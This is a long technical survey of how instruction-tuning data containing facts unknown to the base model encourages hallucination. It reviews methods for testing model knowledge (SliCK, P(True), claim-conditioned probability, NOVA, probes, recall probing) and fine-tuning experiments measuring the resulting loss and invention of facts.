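# How instruction data should handle facts a model does not know

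## Why a correct answer can be a bad training example

Instruction data consists of prompts paired with responses written by people or other language models. Developers use it to turn a general language model into an assistant that answers questions and follows requests. A correct response can still do harm if it contains facts that the model being trained never learned. Training on that response gives the model practice in stating things it has no basis for, and it may do the same when users ask about other subjects.

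### From base model to assistant

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model processes a very large body of text and adjusts its weights to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). It learns facts as a by-product, because it can better predict the word after "The capital of France is" if its weights encode information about Paris. A model's parametric knowledge is the set of facts it can produce from its weights, without documents or search.

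The base model that results from this stage is awkward to use. Goldberg (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a base model given a question may produce an answer, more questions, or a remark that the question is important. All of these follow questions in ordinary text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows this down. Developers continue the same next-token training on prompts paired with target responses, the responses that the model should reproduce. One pair might consist of the prompt "What is the genre of Star Wars?" and the target response "Sci-fi". For a prompt x and a target response with tokens y₁ to y_T, SFT minimises

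loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

so a token that the model already expected costs little and a surprising one costs a lot. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training after the pre-training stage, describes what a model gets out of this: the format, the phrasing and the general shape of a good answer. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the model had the fact beforehand.

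### The imitation argument

Training a model on correct answers it does not know may encourage it to hallucinate, meaning to make false factual statements. People raised this worry before there were experiments on it. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) list Leo Gao (2021), John Schulman (2023) and Goldberg among those who raised it.

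Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder that a correct answer can be a bad training example. He pictured the base model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from the graph. If the graph already links Star Wars to science fiction, an example that asks for the film's genre only teaches the model to output what it already has. But if another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and "Solo" is not in the graph, the correct answer teaches the model to answer even when it doesn't know.

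A little probability shows why the result sounds so sure of itself. Say the writer relied on some fact h that the model lacks. The model cannot condition on h, so the best imitation available to it is an average over the possible facts, weighted by how likely each seems:

p(y) = Σ_h p(y | h) p(h)

Sampling a response from this mixture is equivalent to picking an h at random and then writing as though h were established, so the result is a guess written in the tone of someone who knew.

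A writer may also know less than the model and leave things out or say "I don't know", and a model trained to copy this learns to withhold facts it has. Goldberg expected both errors in small open models trained on ChatGPT's output, because the two models know different things. The small model would learn to make up facts when ChatGPT's answers relied on knowledge it lacked, and to decline questions it could have answered because ChatGPT had declined them. OpenAI (2022) had already listed the problem among ChatGPT's limitations at launch, writing that "the ideal answer depends on what the model knows" rather than on what the human demonstrator knows.

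### One training pair, two models

Gekhman and colleagues' data includes the question "Where is Benedict located?", with the answer "Hubbard County". Their base model, Google's PaLM 2-M, never produced that answer, and its attempts included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. Suppose model A, whose pre-training text covered Benedict well, gives the token "Hubbard" a probability of 0.6, while model B, which like PaLM 2-M lacks the fact, gives it 0.0001 (both numbers are invented). The loss on that token is about 0.5 for A and 9.2 for B, so training on this example pushes B to change much more than A.

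A model that already knows the answer can lower its loss by linking the question more reliably to what is in its weights and by replying with only the place name. Both habits carry over well to other questions.

B has no knowledge to connect the answer to. Goldberg saw two ways for such a model to fit the example. It can memorise the pair, which he considered harmless but of little use, or it can generalise, in which case it learns to make things up. Given several hundred pairs of this kind, B cannot predict which county comes next, but it can predict that the response will be a short, unhedged place name, quite possibly ending in "County". Producing such a name lowers the loss across all of those examples. When B is later asked about a village that its training text never mentioned, it names a plausible county.

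In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) define an intelligent "blind guess" as the single distribution of responses that, if used for every prompt, would give the lowest total loss over the unfamiliar training examples. They hypothesize that a fine-tuned model drifts towards that distribution as questions get less familiar.

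Changing the target response to "I don't know" would make this a good example for B but a bad one for A, because it would train A to withhold a fact it has. No single response to the question suits both models, so checking instruction data for accuracy cannot show whether it is safe to train on.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) defines a training example as knowledge-aligned if the base model knows every claim that the response requires. It reports that in a set of 3,468 crowd-written conversation openings, Qwen 3 4B, a base model with 4 billion parameters, could not consistently recall about a fifth of the claims that depended on knowledge.

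One commenter on Goldberg's post argued that if SFT updates all the weights, it can store the new fact, as pre-training does, and nobody says pre-training teaches a model to lie. That is a fair point, but Becker and colleagues answer that a model needs extensive evidence to learn a new fact reliably and that SFT uses comparatively little data. Another commenter cited OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT results, in which models hallucinated less after SFT alone than after further reinforcement learning (training on scores for the model's own answers). This counts against Goldberg's conclusion that reinforcement learning fixes the problem. But it is weak evidence against the argument itself, because it compares training stages without varying the share of unknown facts in the SFT data. Experiments from 2024 onwards vary that share directly and find more false answers when it rises.

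### Losing a fact and inventing one

Those experiments measure different harms. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) counts a hallucination only when the model gets a question wrong that it answered correctly before fine-tuning. This is loss, where the model can no longer produce a fact it had. Gekhman and colleagues also study what happens to knowledge the model already had. Kang and colleagues study invention, where the model never had the fact and supplies a false one, as it might when asked for the biography of a little-known person.

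The imitation argument predicts that a model will invent facts, but it is less clear why practice at guessing should make the model get questions wrong that it used to answer correctly. Gekhman and colleagues interpret these errors as a sign that the model has learned to guess, while Kaplan and colleagues attribute them mainly to new facts interfering with similar facts the model already stores.

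The two harms also need different tests. To detect loss, a researcher has to compare the model's answers from before and after fine-tuning. Detecting invention means reading the fine-tuned model's answers to questions it failed before. Accuracy scores can't reveal invention on these questions because a refusal (a response that declines to answer or admits ignorance) and a confident falsehood both score zero. Benchmarks that ask for whole biographies mix the two harms.

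A model that stops giving a correct answer may still have the fact in its weights. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) induced errors by changing only the prompt, without fine-tuning. With the altered prompts, three models gave wrong answers to roughly 4% to 24% of questions they had answered correctly in every one of several attempts. Adding an instruction to be factual and precise corrected 9% to 51% of those errors, depending on the model and the prompt. The same instruction helped at most 3.2% of the time on questions the model had never answered correctly. Better prompting can recover some facts that a model has but fails to use. For facts it never had, Simhi and colleagues recommend outside sources or abstention.

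### Counting true and false claims

Short questions have one right answer, but a biography is a mixture. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. They therefore split each response into atomic claims, short statements with one piece of information each, and check every claim against a reference source such as Wikipedia. For a response y with a set of claims A_y,

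f(y) = (number of claims in A_y that the source supports) / |A_y|

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts that it answers. The method assumes that support is beyond debate, that all claims matter equally and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same assumptions and the same two steps of splitting and checking. The score tracks precision only. A model that writes three safe sentences about everyone will do very well.

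Refusals make this worse because studies score them differently. Min and colleagues leave them out of the average, while Becker and colleagues count each one as a fully supported response. The table applies three rules to biographies from four models. Two of the models are from Min and colleagues: InstructGPT, which refused 0.5% of requests, and ChatGPT, which refused 14.2%. The other two are versions of Qwen 3 4B from Becker and colleagues. One had ordinary SFT and refused 4 of 500 requests. The other was trained on responses stripped of claims the base model could not recall, and it refused 252.

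| Model | Refusal scores 0 | Refusal left out | Refusal scores 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| ChatGPT | 50.0 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B, ordinary SFT | 33.3 | 33.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B, unknown claims removed | 26.0 | 52.4 | 76.4 |

Min and colleagues published the middle figures for the first two models, and Becker and colleagues published the right-hand figures for the last two. The other Qwen figures and the right-hand figures for the OpenAI models are calculated from the refusal counts.

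For the Qwen models, the effect of removing unknown claims depends on how refusals are scored. Removing them gains 42 points if a refusal counts as perfect, gains 19 if refusals are excluded, and loses 7 if a refusal counts as worthless. None of these rules is obviously right, because declining to write about an unfamiliar person is better than inventing a biography but not as good as writing a correct one.

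Becker and colleagues also report raw counts, which are more informative. Supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, and their percentages imply that unsupported claims fell much further, from about 9,000 to about 2,000. They found that almost all the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary model hallucinated. They also warn against reading the higher score as better writing at equal coverage, meaning the amount of correct information a model still gives. A FActScore is almost impossible to interpret without a refusal count and a measure of coverage.

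### What a curator can do

Researchers can now test roughly what a given model knows. Goldberg thought that nobody knew this and that SFT therefore could not avoid the problem, which is now too pessimistic. A curator who finds an unknown fact in a correct response has several options. The simplest is to keep the response and accept the risk, perhaps because the fact is worth teaching. Dropping the example removes the risk but also loses whatever else the response could teach. Cutting only the unknown claims preserves more, but someone has to test every claim. The curator can instead replace the response with one sampled from the model itself, on the theory that a model's own answers stay within its knowledge, although a base model can also hallucinate and some of what it has stored is false. Or the curator can replace the response with an admission of ignorance, which is the right lesson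 for that question but may teach the model to claim ignorance on questions it could have answered.

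## How to test whether a model knows a fact

Most of these options require finding out first which facts the model knows. Nobody can look a fact up in the weights, so the tests rely on indirect evidence from the model's answers, the probabilities it assigns to words, or its activations while it processes a claim. The tests vary widely in the resources they require, and two of them can easily give different results for the same fact.

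### SliCK: sampling short answers

Gekhman and colleagues designed SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) for questions with a single short answer. The researcher starts with a question and its correct answer. A base model may not answer a bare question, so each prompt opens with four solved questions of the same type. For example, "What kind of work does Ron Konopka do?" follows four questions and answers about other people's occupations. The researcher gives the model ten such prompts, each with a different random set of solved questions. For each prompt, the model produces one greedy answer, always choosing the most probable next token, and sixteen sampled answers, choosing tokens partly by chance. Each question therefore takes 170 inference runs, 10 greedy and 160 sampled.

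The category depends on how many answers exactly match the correct one. The questions and categories below come from Gekhman and colleagues' data, but the counts are only illustrative.

| Question (correct answer) | Greedy answers correct, of 10 | Sampled answers correct, of 160 | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 10 | 157 | HighlyKnown |
| What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 4 | 62 | MaybeKnown |
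| What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 0 | 11 | WeaklyKnown |
| Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

A fact is HighlyKnown if all ten greedy answers are right and MaybeKnown if only some are. It is WeaklyKnown if no greedy answer is right but at least one sampled answer is, and Unknown if all 170 answers are wrong. The first three categories count as known. For PaLM 2-M, 36% of the questions were Unknown and 24% were HighlyKnown.

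Gekhman and colleagues also checked whether the Unknown label was accurate. Fine-tuning on other questions shouldn't help a model recall a fact it doesn't know, and their fine-tuned models got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

The label can still be wrong in both directions. Exact matching rejects some good answers. Among 100 answers that it marked wrong, Gekhman and colleagues found six paraphrases and four that were merely more or less specific than the reference. Lucky guesses cause the opposite error, because one correct answer in 170 attempts is enough for a fact to count as known. A model that guesses right 2% of the time would get at least one correct answer in about 97% of cases if its attempts were independent. Lucky guesses may partly explain why only 5% of the questions about which country something is in were labelled Unknown, against 53% of those about where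 a person was born, since there are far fewer countries to guess from.

The bigger practical problem is compute, since labelling the full dataset took more than 15 million inference runs. The method also doesn't apply directly to long responses, which have no single answer to match.

### P(True): asking the model to judge an answer

P(True) takes far less compute because it needs only one run of the model. The tester gives the model a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "True". Kadavath and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 so that a model could evaluate its own answers. Gekhman and colleagues applied it to reference answers instead and labelled a fact unknown if the score fell below a threshold.

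They then compared the two methods at thresholds where both labelled the same share of test questions unknown. After fine-tuning, the model correctly answered many more of the questions that P(True) had labelled unknown than of those that SliCK had. A question the model can answer isn't really unknown, so SliCK had separated known from unknown facts better.

P(True) probably mislabelled more answerable questions than SliCK partly because it used only one prompt. SliCK also mislabelled more of them when Gekhman and colleagues ran it with fewer than ten prompts. The other likely reason is that recognising a correct answer and producing it are different abilities. The comparison scored production, which SliCK also measures, so it somewhat favoured SliCK. That seems appropriate for instruction data, since SFT trains a model to produce answers. Gekhman and colleagues call the analysis preliminary,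 and it covers one model.

### Claim-conditioned probability

Most target responses are paragraphs rather than short answers. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) works on paragraphs once someone has split them into atomic claims. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to flag dubious claims in a model's own output.

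The starting point is the probability that the model gave to each word. A low probability is ambiguous, because the model may have been unsure about the fact, about which synonym to use, or about what to mention next. Only doubt about the fact matters here. To isolate it, CCP takes the ten likeliest candidates for each word and swaps them into the claim one at a time. A second, much smaller model then judges whether each new version implies the original, contradicts it or does neither. Versions that do neither drop out of the calculation:

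CCP(word) = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradicting)]

CCP(claim) = 1 − the product of CCP(word) over the words of the claim

Suppose a model writes "He worked as a lawyer", and its probabilities for the last word are 0.40 for "lawyer", 0.10 for "attorney", 0.25 for "dentist" and 0.25 for "young" (as in "a young man"). "Attorney" means the same as "lawyer", "dentist" contradicts the claim, and "young" starts a different kind of statement, so it is left out. The score for "lawyer" is the total probability of the words that agree (0.50) divided by the total for those that agree or contradict (0.75). This gives 0.67, well above the word's raw probability of 0.40. If every other word scores 1, the claim's score is 1 − 0.67, or 0.33.

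So a high score means confidence for a word but doubt for a claim. *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses the claim score and counts claims below the 75th percentile as certain, which matches the original. Becker and colleagues describe the same filter as keeping claims whose CCP exceeds a threshold, which makes sense only if a high score means confidence. They ran Wu and colleagues' code, so the error is probably only in the description. But applying that description to the claim score would keep the claims the model is least sure of.

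The percentile cut-off always marks a quarter of the claims as uncertain, so a base model that knew much more would still get the same number of "unknown" claims.

CCP adds little computing time. Generating and scoring 100 biographies took Fadeeva and colleagues 20.1 seconds with CCP and 18.5 seconds with raw probabilities, excluding the time to split the text into claims. CCP needs access to the model's token probabilities.

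CCP's accuracy is modest. Fadeeva and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen false claim was rated less certain than a randomly chosen true one, where guessing would give 50%. For four models writing in English, CCP scored 58% to 71% and P(True) scored 53% to 61%. On a smaller set of claims that people had checked, CCP reached 78%. In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues got a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on true and on false claims) of only about 62%, even after searching for the best threshold.

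These figures also cover only text that the model wrote itself. They show how well confidence predicts truth in that text, whereas a curator typically has true claims that someone else wrote and wants to know whether the model knew them. Position matters too, as Becker and colleagues point out. If a response names Hubbard County in its first sentence, the model can easily predict the name in the third, whether or not it knew where Benedict was.

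### NOVA's two consistency measures

*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces NOVA, a filter that scores whole training examples rather than individual claims. NOVA has the base model write ten responses to an instruction, then measures how much those responses agree with each other and how many agree with the target response.

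For the instruction, NOVA takes the vector of activations in the model's last layer at the final token of each response, and measures how spread out the ten vectors are:

F_ins = ½ log((2πe)^d · det Σ)

Here d is the length of the vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix. If the responses mean much the same thing, the spread is small and the instruction counts as familiar. The formula fails as written because ten vectors with thousands of dimensions always give a determinant of zero. Si and colleagues' simplified version adds up the eigenvalues of Σ instead, which gives half the total variance plus a constant.

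A model that judges whether one text implies another groups the ten responses by meaning and finds the group that best fits the target response. F_res is that group's share of the ten responses. If the target and six of the responses place a lake in Minnesota, F_res is 0.6. The familiarity of the example is F_res / F_ins, so it rises when more responses match the target and falls when the responses vary more in meaning.

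Both parts are necessary, because a model can be consistently wrong. When Becker and colleagues asked Qwen 3 4B how much of the universe's matter is dark matter, all ten answers were 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The target response gave the correct figure, about 85%. Under the instruction measure, this agreement would count as familiarity, and only the comparison with the target would show that the answers were wrong.

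Comparing sampled responses has other weaknesses. Responses to a request for a short story will differ widely even though no fact is missing. A curator also can't tell from a single score for a whole response which of its fifteen claims is the unknown one. The method also requires many samples. Alpaca, one of the instruction datasets that Si and colleagues filtered, has 52,002 examples, so sampling ten full responses per example means generating about 520,000.

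### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a simple one. The model reads a single atomic claim, and the probe takes the activations h at the last token in a middle layer and computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where p is the estimated probability that the claim is true. The weights w and b come from training on claims that another model has checked against reference documents, such as Wikipedia pages. Training took claims about only 151 to 250 people, works or medical terms, and scoring a new claim takes one pass through the model.

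Probes don't transfer freely between settings. The researchers trained a separate probe for every combination of model, subject area and text source. The probe for Llama 2 7B Chat on biographies rejected every claim.

It is also unclear whether a probe detects what the model knows, because its training labels record only whether each claim is true. The paper interprets the probe's output as what the model "believes", which is plausible because the probe's only input is the model's activations. But the probe could partly be learning that vague claims are usually true and precise dates often aren't, in which case it would reject precise facts that the model knows.

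### Recall probing

Becker and colleagues go back to asking questions, but one claim at a time, so that the method works on long responses. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, splits the target response into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions. For each remaining claim it writes five questions. The base model answers each question twice, and GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer agrees with the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. The claim counts as known if

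- at least two questions yield an agreeing answer, and
- at most two questions yield a contradicting answer.

The first condition guards against questions that give the answer away. The second allows for vague questions that have several correct answers.

One claim in their data was that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Seven of the ten answers agreed, and three contradicted it by naming Lwów, Kraków or Lublin. Each of the five questions had two answers, and the three wrong ones fell under different questions. All five questions therefore had at least one agreeing answer, which easily meets the first condition. But three also had a contradicting answer, one more than the rule allows, so the claim is labeled unknown.

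That verdict is harsh, because nine of the ten answers gave the right year and a separate claim already covered Warsaw being the capital. If two of the wrong cities had appeared in answers to the same question, the claim would have passed with the same seven-to-three tally. A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, passed with only four agreeing answers and six unrelated ones.

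Such cases are a minority, but not negligible. Of the 8,199 claims that the rule labelled unknown for Qwen 3 4B, 392 had at least six agreeing answers. Another 1,575 had no contradicting answers and were labelled unknown only because too few answers counted as agreeing. In one of these, the model described a "language model" where the claim was about a "large language model".

Becker and colleagues tested 39,853 claims from about 3,500 responses, which required nearly 400,000 answers from the base model. They paid about $41 to have GPT-5 mini split the responses, write the questions and judge the answers. At that rate, a million responses would cost roughly $12,000, plus the compute for about 115 million base-model answers. A large lab could afford this, but the expense isn't trivial, and Becker and colleagues say that large datasets will need a cheaper method.

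### Facts a model stores but cannot recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate two things that accuracy scores run together. A model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in a setting like the one where it probably learned it. They test this by giving the model a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the fact, and asking it either to continue the text or to answer a question about what comes next. A model *knows* a fact if it can answer four ordinary questions about it without the passage. Two of them run in the same direction as the source text and two run in reverse, for example from the Boardwalk club to the band that played its first gig there (Oasis). If g(q) is the share of correct answers over eight attempts at question q, then

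encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two passage-based tasks

known: g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both leading models at the time, encoded 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts, but failed to recall 26% to 34% when they had to answer directly. Direct recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but it could directly recall only 63% of the rare facts, compared with 85% of the popular ones. When models could reason before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they had failed to recall directly.

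Missing knowledge is still a large part of the problem for small models. In the Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter model failed to encode 23%. Many of the fine-tuning experiments use models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which are between these two in size.

Repeated sampling can also miss a fact that a model has stored. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model's internal signals indicate that it knows an answer perfectly, but it is very unlikely to produce that answer even once in many attempts, so SliCK would label the fact Unknown.

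It isn't obvious what a curator should do with facts like this. The imitation argument applies to responses that a model has no basis for, but here the model has a basis and can't retrieve it. Training on such a response might teach the model to retrieve the fact rather than to guess. Gekhman and colleagues found that MaybeKnown facts made better training examples than HighlyKnown ones, which gives this idea some support, although WeaklyKnown facts did some harm in long training runs. A test that accepts only perfectly reliable knowledge would probably exclude useful data.

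### Wording, thresholds and new base models

Wording can change a model's answers about individual facts even when it has no significant effect on overall scores. Gekhman and colleagues found that the choice of solved questions in the prompt changed the answers, and the Warsaw claim failed because of how GPT-5 mini had phrased its questions. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect in 104 statistical tests comparing two phrasings of their questions, but they had discarded every fact with an ambiguous question and compared only overall distributions of scores. Those distributions can stay the same if some answers become right while others become wrong. The direction of a question did matter. GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reverse questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, which is another sign that recognition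 tests like P(True) measure something different from recall.

Knowledge also comes in degrees, so every test has to set a cut-off. A fact that a model gets right once in 170 attempts counts as known under SliCK but unknown under Calderon and colleagues' definition. The cut-off can matter more than the choice of model. When Becker and colleagues varied the thresholds of their recall rule for Qwen 3 4B, the share of claims that counted as known ranged from 54% to 85%. Switching the base model to OLMo 3 7B at the default thresholds only changed the share from 79.4% to 80.7%.

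The two models may know different claims despite their similar totals, so a developer who moves to a new base model has to run the test again to get new labels. With recall probing, the developer can reuse the claims and questions, which accounted for about $30 of the $41. A new model would need only its own answers and about $11 of new judgments. SliCK has no similar saving, because nearly all of its cost comes from the 170 answers, which a new model would have to generate again.

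## What training on unknown facts does to a model

Once a test such as SliCK has labelled each fact, researchers can change how many unknown facts a training set contains and measure the effect. Gekhman and colleagues did this with PaLM 2. (The final version of their paper gives the model's size as S, the middle of five sizes, where an earlier version gave M.)

### Varying the share of unknown facts

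The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata, and covered 12 relations, such as where a person was born or which music label represents a band. Each training set had 6,142 questions with correct answers, and the sets differed only in their share of Unknown facts, which ranged from none to all. After training, the model answered 10,481 other questions about the same relations without access to documents. No subject or answer appeared in both training and test sets, so training could not supply any test answers. Differences in test accuracy therefore come almost entirely from questions the base model could already answer, so the experiment measures how much existing knowledge the model loses rather than how often it invents facts.

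The researchers compared two stopping points. The first, called early stopping, was when the model scored best on a separate development set, after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data). The second was after 50 epochs, by which time the model could reproduce every training answer.

Accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose, whatever the length of training, and it fell most in the long runs. The model also learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the early stopping point, it gave the training answer for most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Development accuracy then declined as the model learned the remaining examples.

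The training sets were all the same size, so those with more unknown facts had fewer known ones. To separate the two effects, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the unknown examples without replacing them. With early stopping, the deletion made almost no difference. At 50 epochs, models trained on the full sets did worse than those trained on only the known examples, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts. Training on only the known examples did little damage even after 50 epochs, so long training alone was not enough to cause the harm.

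Gekhman and colleagues call the unknown examples "neutral" at early stopping because deleting them neither helps nor hurts the model. Replacing them with known examples, however, would have improved it.

### What the regression predicts

Gekhman and colleagues recorded accuracy after every epoch for every mixture and fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has fitted, divided by the size of the whole training set, and U is the same for unknown examples. If half the training set is unknown and the model has fitted all the known examples but none of the unknown ones, K is 0.5 and U is 0, so the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%. Once the model has also fitted the unknown examples, U is 0.5 and the prediction drops by 4.15 points to 36.4%, which slightly more than cancels the gain from the known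 examples.

The line accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. It is less accurate at the extreme. For a model that has fitted a training set made up entirely of unknown facts, it predicts 28.6% accuracy, but the measured figure was 25.8%. The regression alone could not establish the cause, because U rises with training time, but the deletion experiment makes training time an unlikely explanation.

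Training on unknown facts also lowered accuracy on relations absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues tested seven of these, including who founded an organisation and who wrote a book, after discarding five candidates that overlapped too much with the training questions. The line for these relations was 36.2 + 3.2 × K − 3.0 × U. The same half-unknown training set would lower accuracy from 37.8% to 36.3%, a loss of 1.5 points compared with 4.2 on the trained relations.

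### Partly known facts make the best training set

In another experiment, each training set contained facts from a single SliCK category, except one that kept the natural mixture. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent at early stopping and then after 50 epochs.

| Training facts | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
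| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

The overall accuracy of the model trained on unknown facts fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. This understates the damage, because a third of the test questions were unknown and the model got nearly all of those wrong throughout. On HighlyKnown questions, accuracy fell by 40 points, a net loss of about 980 correct answers out of 2,464 questions.

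The best training facts were the ones the model sometimes got right, labeled MaybeKnown. Training on them instead of HighlyKnown facts raised scores by 3.1 points overall and by almost 10 points on MaybeKnown questions, with practically no loss on other questions. This is likely because a model has little left to learn from an answer it already gives every time, whereas a MaybeKnown example gives it practice at retrieving a fact it can recall only with some prompts.

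A curator may not need to seek these facts out. With early stopping, the natural mixture did as well as the MaybeKnown set, even though over a third of the questions in the source data were Unknown. With longer training, the natural mixture lost some accuracy, while the MaybeKnown set lost hardly any.

### Facts the model has seen but stored weakly

Fine-tuning on facts that a model has seen but knows poorly can also do harm. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) pre-trained a model on artificial facts, some of which appeared far more often than others, then fine-tuned it on questions about either the most frequent or the least frequent facts. Fine-tuning on the frequent facts gave about 10% better accuracy on new questions, although the model had seen every fact in pre-training and could complete all of them in their original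 form. The gap shrank with more pre-training, as the model learned the rare facts better.

They repeated the comparison on Llama 7B with real facts. Every training question had one of three answers: USA, soccer or actor. One set asked about well-known subjects ("In what country is Chrysler?") and the other about obscure ones ("In what country is Robinson?"). The test questions all had other answers, so a model that had only learned to say "actor" would fail. Training on well-known subjects gave 44.5% accuracy and training on obscure ones gave 37.4%. The model scored 20.1% without fine-tuning, so even training on obscure subjects helped, presumably by teaching it to answer in the right format.

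Ghosal and colleagues explain the gap as a shortcut. If the name in a question calls up little from memory, the model can still make a good guess from the type of question, since "actor" is a common answer about occupations. They worked this out for a transformer with a single layer, where the strength of a stored fact is

S = φ(a)ᵀ W φ(s)

Here φ(s) and φ(a) are the vectors for the subject and the answer, and W is the matrix that stores associations between them. During fine-tuning, the change in the model's attention to the subject is proportional to

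(how far the subject points to the right answer) − (how far the question type does)

A weakly stored fact makes the first term small. If the difference is negative, the update reduces attention to the subject in every question of that type, even when the model knows the subject well. Training on strongly stored facts increases that attention again. Facts with a low S disappear from the model's answers first because they need more attention to outweigh the generic guess, but they remain in W.

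Two observations in Llama fit this account. The model trained on obscure subjects paid less attention to the names in test questions. It also did about as well as the other model on the most popular fifth of the test questions, but fell behind as the questions became more obscure. Matching the training data to obscure test questions therefore made the model worse at answering them.

Adding the lesser-known half of a dataset to the better-known half can also reduce accuracy. On history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, Llama 7B scored 61.4% after training on the more familiar half, 58.8% after training on both halves and 55.6% after training on the less familiar half. On two other datasets, training on a random half worked nearly as well as training on the most popular half, which suggests that a moderate number of well-known facts offsets much of the harm from obscure ones.

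Despite the apparent conflict, these results may be compatible with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that the best-known facts are not the best training data, because the popular half of a dataset covers a broad range of facts. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown facts together made up 47% of the questions, so a "top half" would contain both. Ghosal and colleagues ranked short-answer questions by the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page and did not test whether the model knew each fact. The obscure half of a real dataset therefore probably includes facts the model never learned, and only their artificial experiment isolates the effect of weak storage.

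### Which questions suffer most

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people so that they could be sure which facts the model knew. Each person had a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. The researchers taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the details of 2,000 of these people through further pre-training and kept the other 1,000 unknown. They used half of the known people for training questions and the other half for the test.

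They first fine-tuned the model for three epochs on known facts of all four types, then repeated the training with only unknown facts for one type. Accuracy on that type fell by more than half, for example from 54.9% to 25.2% for birth years. The other three types, which still had known training examples, lost only about 3% of their accuracy on average. Real questions from Wikidata, which had no known training examples, lost about 18%.

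Dang and colleagues then replaced between 5% and 100% of the facts of one type with unknown ones. When they kept the remaining known facts of that type, accuracy declined gradually at first and steeply only when unknown facts dominated. When they removed the remaining known facts, accuracy dropped sharply even with a small number of unknown facts. They conclude that the share of unknown facts within a type matters more than the share in the whole dataset. Some of the drop may have occurred simply because removing the known facts also removed useful practice with that type of question. In either case, a dataset with a low overall share of unknown facts could still reduce accuracy if those facts all concern one type, such as drug doses.

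The harm also spread to other tasks, and it spread more to tasks with similar wording than to tasks with the same meaning. For example, one training task asked whether a person's birth year was odd. Asking whether it was *even* uses nearly the same words but means the opposite, while asking whether someone's "year of birth, when considered as an integer" falls among "odd values" means the same thing in different words. Across 12 such tasks, training on unknown people cut accuracy by 25.6% on the task itself, 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. This could be a problem for instruction data that uses a few templates for thousands of questions.

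### Results on other models

Gekhman and colleagues used one base model, but others have since found the same pattern in several model families. Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the decline on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) reports that LLaMA 7B did best when trained on known facts, worse when trained on a mixture, and worst when trained on unknown facts.

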